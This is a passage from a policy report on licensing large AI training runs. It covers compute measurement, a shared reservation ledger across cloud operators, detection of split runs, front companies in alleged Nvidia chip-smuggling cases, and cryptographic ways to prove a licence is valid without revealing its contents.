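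An issuer could prevent this by tying each licence to one operator. But a company may need to use several operators, because no single operator has enough chips available or because the company doesn't want to depend on one supplier. To hold such a company to its cap, the operators have to measure compute in the same way, and somebody has to add up their measurements.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

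Heim and colleagues describe two ways for an operator to estimate a customer's compute. A theoretical estimate combines billing records, which are hard for the customer to falsify, with an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate uses measurements made during the run instead of the assumption.

Counters built into the chips give the most direct measurement, because they record the instructions each chip has executed. Power consumption is a rougher guide. A working chip draws much more electricity than an idle one, but the draw does not rise in proportion to the operations performed, so the operator has to calibrate for each type of chip. Network traffic shows which machines are working on the same job. It can also show that machines outside the data center are taking part, which would mean the operator is supplying only part of the compute for a larger run.

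An assumed utilisation can be badly wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, estimates that training its largest model took about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which would be 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP at top speed. Using utilisation measured while training a smaller model, the paper estimates that the chips performed 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 65% of that maximum. Assuming 30% utilisation would have given less than half the paper's estimate. An operator that made the same mistake with a large run would record 10^26 FLOP when the chips had performed 2.2 × 10^26.

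The paper also gives a formula for checking the result, which is 6 × the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator can't see the parameter or token count, but the holder could declare both to the issuer, whose staff could compare the formula's result with the chip-hours.

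Even experts' conversions can be hard to reproduce. Heim and colleagues equate 10^26 FLOP with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak chip speed used in this report's examples, the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so they presumably assumed a slower version of the chip or included a margin. The issuer should publish one table of chip speeds for every operator to use.

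The table must also account for number formats, because an operator that assumed 16-bit arithmetic when the run used faster 8-bit arithmetic would record only half the operations. American export rules avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. The result, called total processing performance (TPP), is about 16,000 for an H100 in either format. A licence could use a similar unit, but a holder that learned to train equally well with 8-bit numbers would then get twice as much training from the same cap.

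### Which computation to count

Developers sometimes discard part of a run because training has gone wrong. If the example cluster of 100,000 chips lost five days this way, it would have performed 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP that contributed nothing to the finished model, and there is a question of whether to count them against the licence. The same question applies to small experiments before the main run, which help to design the model but aren't part of its training.

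In reinforcement learning, the total can differ severalfold depending on the rule for counting compute. The model produces answers, software scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) estimates that producing an answer takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on it takes 6. If the model needs ten attempts to get one correct answer and trains only on that one, producing the answers takes 20 and training takes 6. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than three quarters of the compute.

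The compute used to generate synthetic data, which one model produces for training another, is harder to count because it may have been used months earlier at a different operator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the general problem FLOP "laundering". The results of earlier computation enter the training run as ordinary data, so the recorded total leaves out the compute that produced them.

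The easiest rule to enforce would count everything the holder runs on the chips booked under the licence, including failed attempts, experiments and the generation of answers. The operator would not have to work out what each job was for. The issuer could set the cap somewhat higher to allow for waste, and an unlucky company could apply for an extension. For synthetic data from elsewhere, the issuer would still have to rely on the holder's declaration, which it could check only by asking the supplier.

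### Reserving part of the cap

Heim and colleagues suggest that operators share information to find training runs split between them, and that they might pause a run that exceeds its approved compute. A shared ledger could stop the excess before it happened. It would work like a hotel's hold on a guest's credit card. Before starting, an operator would reserve part of the cap, and afterwards it would report the amount used and release the rest. At any moment,

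available compute = cap − compute already used − open reservations.

In this example, a licence has a cap of 10^26 FLOP and there are four operators, A to D. The table gives amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Event | Used | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B reserves 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| C reserves 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D asks for 1 and the ledger refuses | 0 | 10 | 0 |
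| A finishes after using 4 and releases 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| D asks again and reserves 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Without the ledger, D would have seen a genuine licence with a cap ten times the size of the order. The released compute can go only to another part of the same run. Once the holder reports that the whole run is finished, anything left lapses.

The ledger must handle requests for the same licence one at a time. Otherwise C and D could both ask when 2 × 10^25 remained, and both be approved. Each reservation also needs an end date, or a cancelled order would tie up part of the cap permanently.

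Utilisation causes more trouble. At 40%, A's reservation of 5 × 10^25 FLOP lasts the example cluster about 14 and a half days. At 50% it lasts less than 12, and A would then need a larger reservation, which might not be available. It would be safer to reserve on the assumption of high utilisation, such as *Thomson*'s 65%, and later count the measured figure against the licence. But a job that needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP would then keep 6.5 × 10^25 reserved until it finished. Operators could reduce the excess by reporting measurements every day and releasing what they clearly won't need.

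If the ledger broke down, no operator could make a new reservation, but existing runs could continue up to the amounts already reserved. The issuer is the obvious choice to keep the ledger because it already knows the holder and the cap. An operator needs only a yes or no to its request and should not see its competitors' reservations.

A dishonest operator could under-report a good customer's use so that the customer has more of its cap left. The issuer's auditors could catch this by comparing the reports with the operator's invoices, which the operator has a strong reason to get right.

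### The yearly allowance for chip buyers

American export rules recently included a limit that applied across sellers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let each buyer outside China and other restricted countries receive chips with up to 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per calendar year, from all sellers together, without a licence. That is about 1,680 H100s, which could perform roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation.

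The allowance belonged to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. Before each shipment, the seller had to obtain a signed statement that the buyer had not yet received its full allowance for the year. It had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS. The buyer had to tell BIS as soon as it received the shipment that used up its allowance. An official notice, BIS (2025), adds that exporters had to enter a special code in their electronic export filings and could not use the exception for sales through distributors.

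BIS could have added up shipments from these records, but the rule gave sellers no running total to consult. Suppose a buyer had received 20 million TPP and ordered another 6 million from each of two sellers. It had not yet received 26.9 million, so it could truthfully sign both statements and end up with 32 million. The American check on radioactive material has a similar gap. A ledger that counts reservations closes this gap. It is also faster than a report due within 30 days, by which time the example cluster could have completed its 29-day run.

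It is not known how well the allowance would have worked, because BIS announced that it was dropping the rule two days before companies had to start complying (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule formally stayed in force for another year and a half. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) noted that the department was not enforcing the rule but had not formally repealed it. BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the allowance too, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

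The replacement rule limits rented computing power as well as exported chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Now a data center anywhere in the world may need an American licence for its advanced chips if it gives companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s.

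National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit covers one data center or several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. On that description, nobody would add up the capacity a customer rented from three unconnected operators for separate jobs. The rule also limits the computing power a customer can use at one time, not the total number of operations it performs, so operators could comply without keeping the running count that a training licence needs.

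### Finding runs that nobody reserved

A ledger counts only the compute that operators report as licensed training, so a company could keep a run off the ledger by dividing it into pieces that each look too small to need a licence. This is called "structuring", a banking term for the way criminals split a large payment to stay below the amount that banks must report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that operators could usually detect it.

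Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten operators can host the largest runs, that these operators know their customers and record hardware, time and network traffic, and that they share data on large workloads with one another or with a regulator. The data sharing is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist consider the obstacle mainly political. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. A method that forced a cheating developer to take three years or more would count as a success, because the rest of the field would have advanced further by then.

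Their method first sorts individual workloads by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. It counts as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 for each piece.

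A second step adds up one customer's possible training workloads, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, the customer is inspected. Splitting training into pieces and running them in sequence therefore doesn't help a customer evade the check, provided the operators know that the same customer is behind all of them. Disguising the work doesn't help much either, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training requires.

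Seferis and Fist argue for these claims but did not test the method on real or simulated workloads. Their speed threshold would probably also catch many innocent customers. A threshold that stretched 10^26 FLOP over three years would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, which 2,600 H100s reach at 40% utilisation. Clusters of that size are no longer unusual. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect these to affect few customers, but inspectors might face far more cases than the two expect.

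Seferis and Fist do acknowledge one case of failure, when the pieces of a training run exchange almost no data. Researchers have cut communication about 500-fold, though only with four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist think that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave noticeable traffic at the largest scale.

The volume of traffic between sites would not by itself reveal a training run split across cloud providers. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored in two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes. If the sites exchanged it 200 times during a 29-day run, each would send 400 terabytes, or about 1.3 gigabits per second on average, and data centres routinely carry much more than that. Seferis and Fist have a better argument, based on the pattern of the traffic, because an ordinary training job sends almost nothing outside and these exchanges would come at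 regular intervals. But an operator would first have to suspect that the job was training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that no one has systematically tested how well classifiers recognise training that a customer is trying to disguise.

### Counting on the chip

If chips counted their own computation reliably, the issuer would depend less on the operators' reports. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic, which chip makers could adapt to compare use with a licensed maximum. But Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software could probably tamper with them. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed case, between the AI chip and everything the chip communicates with.

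Adding up the operation counts from thousands of chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip 1 performs 10 operations and sends its result to chips 2 and 3, which each perform 5 more. If chips 2 and 3 both include the work behind the result they received, they report 15 each, or 30 together, although the three chips performed only 20. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sending a verifiable "receipt" with each result, detailed enough to show where the operations behind it came from so that nobody counts them twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes also logging the amount and hash of any outside data. An inspector could then see that a run had used a large outside file and ask how the licence holder had produced it.

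Ansari rates counting on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly expect that states could get around both built-in features and external monitoring devices until research has advanced substantially. Ansari rates billing records as usable now, but notes that they do not give a total across operators. A ledger would supply that total years before the chips could.

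### Chips the holder owns

Billing records do not cover chips that the holder owns. Suppose a company reserves its full 10^26 FLOP with outside operators and also runs 20,000 H100s in its own building. In 29 days at 40% utilisation, those chips would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the cap, and none of it would appear in the ledger. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at top speed, so a site of 20,000 would have been well below the threshold.

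The licence should therefore require the holder to list its own data centers and enter their use in the ledger as an outside operator would. The issuer would need independent evidence to check those entries. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure a data center's power use, and inspectors could compare those measurements with the declared work. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts for the chips alone, which would be hard to hide from the electricity supplier.

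Power readings can show that chips were busy, but not what they were doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, but uses all of it to train one model. The ledger would record a run of 10^26 FLOP as 2 × 10^25. Counting all the site's compute against the cap would remove the incentive to lie, but would also penalise a company that really was serving customers. A fairer rule would exempt customer work only on machines with too little network capacity between them to join a large training run. Inspectors could check this by looking at the cables and switches. The company would be less free to move chips between jobs, unless it let inspectors examine its records of what the machines had run.

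## Shell companies, borrowed licences and the real holder

A ledger can show how much compute a licence holder uses in total, but not whether the holder is training the model for somebody else. Sellers of AI chips have a similar problem. The United States requires a licence to export advanced chips to China, and prosecutors have charged several groups with buying Nvidia chips through companies that hid the real customer.

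### Three companies accused of buying for others

Janford Realtor was a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a real-estate transaction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, and two other people used it as a front to buy chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other containing 50 H200 chips. The department alleges that the group wrote fake contracts, lied about the destination and received over $3.89 million from China.

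FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* adds that the company used a phony office address and Ho tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty". Police arrested all four defendants in November 2025. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the claims about Janford as allegations.

A much larger case involves Super Micro Computer, which builds servers, the machines that hold AI chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and a manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, directed a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for itself. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. At least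 $510 million worth allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. To get the orders past Super Micro's own controls, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

The third defendant, a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states.

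Earthmade Computer, unlike Janford, was in the hardware business. Prosecutors say that its owner, Greg Lui, bought over $300 million worth of restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, which required no licence. He allegedly gave manufacturers false documents about who would use them. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million in total. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

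Officers arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. He faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, and no court had yet ruled on them.

Most of these details come from indictments, and Liaw, for one, denies the charges. A Texas case is better established because a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the U.S. attorney describes the company, Hao Global, as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". Its owner paid for the chips with more than $50 million in transfers that investigators traced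 to China.

A false customer can obtain enough hardware for a very large training run. At about $280,000 a server, the price in the Earthmade order, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips at eight per server. By the earlier arithmetic, that many H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. At the same price, all of Company-1's purchases would come to about 71,000 chips, which would reach that total in about 41 days.

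### Dummy servers and checks by eye

Company-1 claimed to be storing its servers in rented warehouses. Super Micro's compliance staff inspected them in August 2025 and, according to EconoTimes, recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for it and changing their labels and serial numbers. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived.

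An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers is only checking labels. Inspecting the boxes more closely might not have helped much, but asking about the business could have. At Earthmade's price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million, and few companies would leave that much fast-ageing equipment in a warehouse. With eight H100s in each server, the chips alone would have drawn up to 12 megawatts if they had been running, but the claim that the servers were in storage explained why they drew no power.

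A better inspection would have the inspector pick servers at random, ask staff to switch them on, and give them a calculation that a replica could not perform. If a share f of the machines are dummies, the chance that k random tests all miss them is about (1 − f)^k. Suppose a licence holder has listed 20,000 chips in its own data center but has replaced a quarter of them with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, to train a model that never appears in the ledger. Seventeen tests would have a more than 99% chance of exposing this. The inspector has to choose the machines, because the holder's staff would know which ones work.

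An inspector can also check a chip's identity. An H100 contains its own secret key and can use it to sign a random number, which a replica with a copied serial number can't do. But a replica could pass the number over the internet to the real chip and return the answer. The inspector may be able to detect the extra delay, but only by knowing how long the chip normally takes to sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 2,500 kilometres away adds at least 25 milliseconds.

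### Stolen, lent or held by a front

An AI operator could be wrong about the holder in three ways. A thief could be using the licence without the holder's knowledge. The holder could have lent it to a company that has no licence, perhaps because the issuer refused one. Or the holder could be a front that applied on behalf of a hidden client.

Prosecutors allege that Janford was a front. Company-1 was closer to a lender, because it allegedly placed orders in its own name for customers in China. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three men used the names of companies in Thailand as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China. Whether those names were lent or stolen depends on whether the companies had agreed.

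Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) reports that one of the men involved, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 and certified that they were not for China. By January 2024 he had paid over $20 million. But the chip manufacturer, which had not taken the order itself, could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the order fell through. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also fell through. The manufacturer's attempt to verify the supposed user stopped the sale, which English's signed certificates would not have done.

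### What proof of the key can show

Asking the customer to sign a random number with the holder's secret key stops someone who has copied only the licence file. A thief who has also taken the key would pass, so the issuer should confirm each booking with a named official at the holder through a separate channel. One phone call would usually be enough, because the victim of a theft wants to stop it. The holder could also notice a reservation in the ledger that it never made.

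The signing test can't detect lending, because the borrower can forward the random number to the holder, who can sign it and send it back within a second without handing over the key. Asking for a fresh signature every hour would show only that the holder was still cooperating. The issuer could make holders more reluctant to hand over a key by having it control their other licences too, but they could still sign on the borrower's behalf.

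A front passes honestly, in a sense, because it really is the holder and the key is its own.

### Company identifiers

The operator can learn more about a company from its legal entity identifier (LEI), a unique 20-character code. Regulators set up the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks struggled to work out which parts of Lehman Brothers owed them money. Over 2.5 million companies and other bodies now have an LEI. The public record for each code includes the company's legal name, address and number in the national company register, and the company has to renew the record every year.

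The last two characters of an LEI are a check on the other 18. Software replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, reads the result as one long number and divides it by 97. A correct code leaves a remainder of 1. This catches nearly all typing mistakes, but it doesn't stop fraud, since anyone can calculate the two characters.

An LEI in the licence would keep an operator from confusing two companies with similar names. The code also stays the same when a company changes its name, and the record can include earlier names. If Ho had managed to rename Janford, an operator could have seen from the record that the supposed AI company had recently called itself a realtor.

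Because the codes are public, a customer can quote somebody else's. A newer, signed form, the verifiable LEI or vLEI, prevents this. The foundation that runs the LEI system authorises issuers, which sign a credential for each company, and the company's representatives can get credentials that state their roles, such as finance director. If sellers had required a vLEI, English would have needed a credential from the Thai company before he could order in its name. This would have stopped him from using the name without the company's knowledge, but not if the company had agreed to lend it.

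Neither an LEI nor a vLEI identifies the people who own a company. The LEI record can list a parent company that includes the business in its consolidated accounts, but it doesn't list owners who are individuals. A lawfully registered front company can obtain both.

### Ownership registers

An ownership register lists a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The usual threshold for being listed is a quarter of the shares.

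The United States has largely abandoned its register of company owners. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required an estimated 32 million companies to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, including companies like Janford and Hao Global. Foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, but can leave out American owners. Even under the original rules, a cloud company could not have read the register, which was open only to officials and, with the customer's consent, banks.

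EU law requires every member state to keep a register of companies' real owners. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ended the public's right to read these registers, ruling that it intruded too far into owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put that part into national law. A company checking a future business partner can qualify if it is trying to avoid money laundering or terrorist financing. An AI operator checking a training licence might not, so a licensing law would need to give operators access explicitly.

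Even a complete and accurate register might not have exposed the chip cases. Prosecutors say Ho and Li did own Janford, so a truthful entry would have named two US residents, one of them a US citizen. Buyers in China didn't need shares in Janford or Hao Global, because they could pay for the chips. Owners can also stay below the threshold, for instance if five partners hold 20% each, although the rules still cover people who control a company by other means.

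A company's home country can mislead in the same way. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. If officials looked only at the buyer's own address, Janford would qualify. An issuer of AI training licences should therefore ask each applicant who owns it, who is paying for the run and who will receive the model.

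### Tying the licence to one training run

The issuer can write details of the holder's training run into the licence, and the operator would compare each one with what it sees. A borrower would then have to imitate the holder's run to use the licence.

| What the licence names | What the operator compares | A sign of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Where the booked chips are | A booking at an unlisted data center |
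| Accounts | Who logs in and starts jobs | Another company's staff run the training |
| Payers | Who sends each payment | A company outside the licence pays |
| Training plan | Number of chips, dates and total compute | The run differs greatly from the plan |
| Recipients | Where very large files go | The finished model goes to a third party |

Payments look especially useful, judging by the chip cases. Earthmade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies normally earn money by carrying goods, so when one buys servers on this scale, the seller has good reason to ask who they are for. Hao Global's bank could likewise have asked why a company with almost no assets was receiving $50 million.

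The operator sees only the last payment. A hidden client can pay the holder, who then pays the operator from an account listed on the licence. The issuer should therefore examine where the money comes from before granting the licence, and require the holder to report any large new source of funds. Foreign money alone is weak evidence of a front, because many honest companies have foreign investors.

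The training plan is a short file that the holder gives the issuer in advance. For the example cluster, it might specify 100,000 chips for 29 days, along with the planned number of parameters and tokens. The operator would notice a borrower that wanted a smaller or longer run, but not one that ordered the same number of chips for the same dates, because the operator can't see the code or the data. The plan could also include a hash of the training program, which an inspector with access to the machines could check against the program that ran.

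Before the training run ends, the operator has to control who can receive the model. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a 2-terabyte model, like the one in the earlier example, in about 27 minutes. An alert that staff read the next morning would come too late, so the operator's software should block large transfers to any destination that the licence doesn't list.

The operator's employees may help a customer get round these checks. Liaw was a senior vice president and a director of Super Micro, and prosecutors accuse him of helping to deceive its compliance team to increase sales. An operator should therefore not let its sales staff decide whether a booking matches the licence. The software should also send any mismatch straight to the issuer, so that a manager who wants to keep a $140 million customer can't suppress it.

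These measures would catch a borrower that uses its own staff, accounts or money, but not a holder that trains a client's model with its own engineers, pays for it from its own account and secretly hands over a copy months later. To discover that, the issuer would need an informant, or evidence that the client was using the model. The issuer could still deter some holders by making them answerable for everything done under their licence, including what happens to the finished model. This would work better on an established AI company than on a front, which has little to lose.

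### Joint ventures, contractors and new companies

An honest project can look like one that is using a borrowed licence. Two companies in a joint venture may share the chips and the finished model. A contractor's engineers may start the training jobs, or an investor may pay the operator directly. A new AI company may resemble Hao Global on paper, with hardly any assets and tens of millions of dollars from outsiders. Developers change their plans when an experiment gives an unexpected result. If every mismatch stopped a training run, established companies that train with their own staff and money would have a large advantage over other developers.

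Most of these arrangements need only be disclosed to the issuer. A licence can name both partners in a joint venture, list an investor among the payers and give a contractor's engineers their own credentials. Lending differs from collaboration in that the issuer has not approved the borrower. The issuer should also ask about a mismatch before any shutdown. If it allowed a day for an answer, the example cluster would use at most 3.5% of its cap in that time.

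The cost is bearable for the largest runs. If the checks cost a developer $500,000, that would be about 0.4% of a $140 million run. If legislators later extended licensing to runs that cost $5 million, the same checks would add 10%, so they would have to simplify them. Some developers would object more to revealing their partners and plans than to the cost. (Cryptography may allow a holder to prove some of these facts without disclosing them.)

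Delay is harder to justify, because if the issuer took three weeks to approve a new contractor, the 29-day run would be nearly over. The issuer could let the holder add contractors immediately and report them the same day, as long as those contractors couldn't take the model away. A new payer or a new recipient of the finished model should still need approval first, because a hidden client would usually have to be one or the other.

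## Proving a licence is valid without showing its contents

An operator that checks a licence may also be competing with the developer that holds it. From the compute cap and dates, the operator could estimate roughly how large the developer's next model will be and when to expect it. If the licence lists other sites, the operator also learns who the developer's other suppliers are, which could weaken the developer's position in price negotiations. If the licence requires testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the operator learns that the issuer thinks the model might have that ability.

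The operator needs to know only that the licence is valid and covers its own order. Cryptographers have methods for proving this without revealing the rest of a document, and Europe's new identity wallet uses the simplest of them.

### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

A digital identity wallet is a phone app for official credentials, such as a national identity card. Its user can show a website one fact from a credential, such as that they are over 18, while keeping their name and address private. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for every EU member state to provide one.

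Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, quote two privacy rules from the EU regulation behind it. The design must not let the bodies that issue credentials track how people use them. It must also allow techniques that ensure unlinkability, which means that nobody can tell whether two showings came from the same credential. (The official text said "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025.)

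### Salted hashes

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) defines a format called SD-JWT that lets a holder show some fields of a signed file and hide others. Suppose a training licence has five fields that can be hidden. For each one, the issuer joins the field's name and value to a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the result. The issuer then signs a file containing the five hashes in shuffled order and gives it to the holder, along with the five values and their salts. To book chips at a data center, the holder sends the operator the signed file and the values and salts for only two fields.

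| Field | Invented value | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10^26 FLOP | Value, salt and hash |
| First site | Data center A | Value, salt and hash |
| Second site | Data center B | Hash only |
| Safety condition | A biological-weapons test before release | Hash only |
| Approved payers | Two named companies | Hash only |

The operator checks the issuer's signature on the file. It then hashes each of the two disclosed values with its salt and looks for the result among the five hashes. If the holder had changed the cap, its hash would not be among them. The salts stop the operator from guessing the hidden values. The issuer can also add decoy hashes, which match no real value, to hide how many sites the licence lists.

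The holder signs the usual random number together with the operator's name and a hash of everything the holder shows, so the operator can't present the signature to another operator as its own.

Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from letting holders hide any field that a checker needs to judge whether the document is valid. Their examples include the issuer, the start and end dates and the holder's key, so a developer could not hide its licence's dates under this rule. The same rule should apply to any safety condition that the operator has to enforce.

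SD-JWT also can't show that a cap is large enough without revealing the cap. The hashes and the issuer's signature are the same each time the licence is shown, so two operators that compare files can tell they saw the same licence. The issuer can prevent this by making a batch of copies, each with new salts and a new holder's key, so that the holder can show each operator a different copy. But the issuer could still recognise any copy that an operator sent back to it.

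### BBS signatures

When a licence has a BBS signature, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, the holder gives the checker a zero-knowledge proof instead of the signature itself, as Kalos and Bernstein (2026) explain in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the holder has the issuer's signature on a list of fields that includes the ones shown. The holder uses new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs from one licence look no more alike than proofs from two different licences. Even the issuer can't match a proof to the signature behind it.

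*SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes another method, in which the issuer keeps its ordinary signatures and the holder uses a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof to show that they are valid. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that a BBS proof takes 10 milliseconds and 1 kilobyte in the simplest case, compared with about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes for the general-purpose kind. That difference may matter on a phone, but it is negligible for a 29-day training run. An issuer of AI licences could therefore choose the slower method and leave its signing equipment unchanged.

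### Proving that the cap is large enough

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a way to attach a range proof to a BBS signature.

Suppose that the licence counts compute in units of 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP is then 100 units, and the customer orders 30. The holder first makes a commitment to the cap, which works like a sealed envelope:

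C = cap × G + s × H

G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The random number s hides the cap, and the holder has no practical way to find a different cap that gives the same C. The BBS proof shows that the cap hidden in C is the one the issuer signed.

The holder now has to prove that the cap minus 30 is not negative. The difference is 70, or 1000110 in binary. The holder commits separately to each of the seven digits and proves that each is 0 or 1, without revealing which. The operator multiplies these commitments by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, adds them up and checks that the total matches C − 30 × G. Seven binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 127, so the cap must be at least 30 units. If the cap were 10 units, the digits would have to represent −20, which is impossible because none of them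 can be negative.

The same method works for dates. Bormann gives the example of proving that a credential has not expired without revealing its expiry date. A licence holder would prove that the licence ends after the planned end of the training run. Bormann's draft normally limits the range to 2^64 values, and 10^26 FLOP is about 2^86 FLOP, so a licence would have to state compute in units larger than one FLOP.

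If the holder agreed to prove whether the cap met any threshold the operator named, the operator could still discover the cap. Seven well-chosen thresholds are enough to identify it among 128 possible values. The holder should therefore prove only that the cap covers the order.

### Checking for withdrawal through a status list

None of these proofs shows whether the issuer has since withdrawn the licence. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, warns that status checks can let the issuer see each use of a credential, as OCSP queries let certificate issuers see which websites people visited.

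*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes a status list to avoid this. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a long row of bits, where the bit shows whether the credential is valid, then signs and publishes the whole row. A checker downloads the row and reads the bit at the right position. The issuer learns that somebody fetched the list, but not which credential they were checking. If another organisation hosts the list, the issuer doesn't learn who fetched it either.

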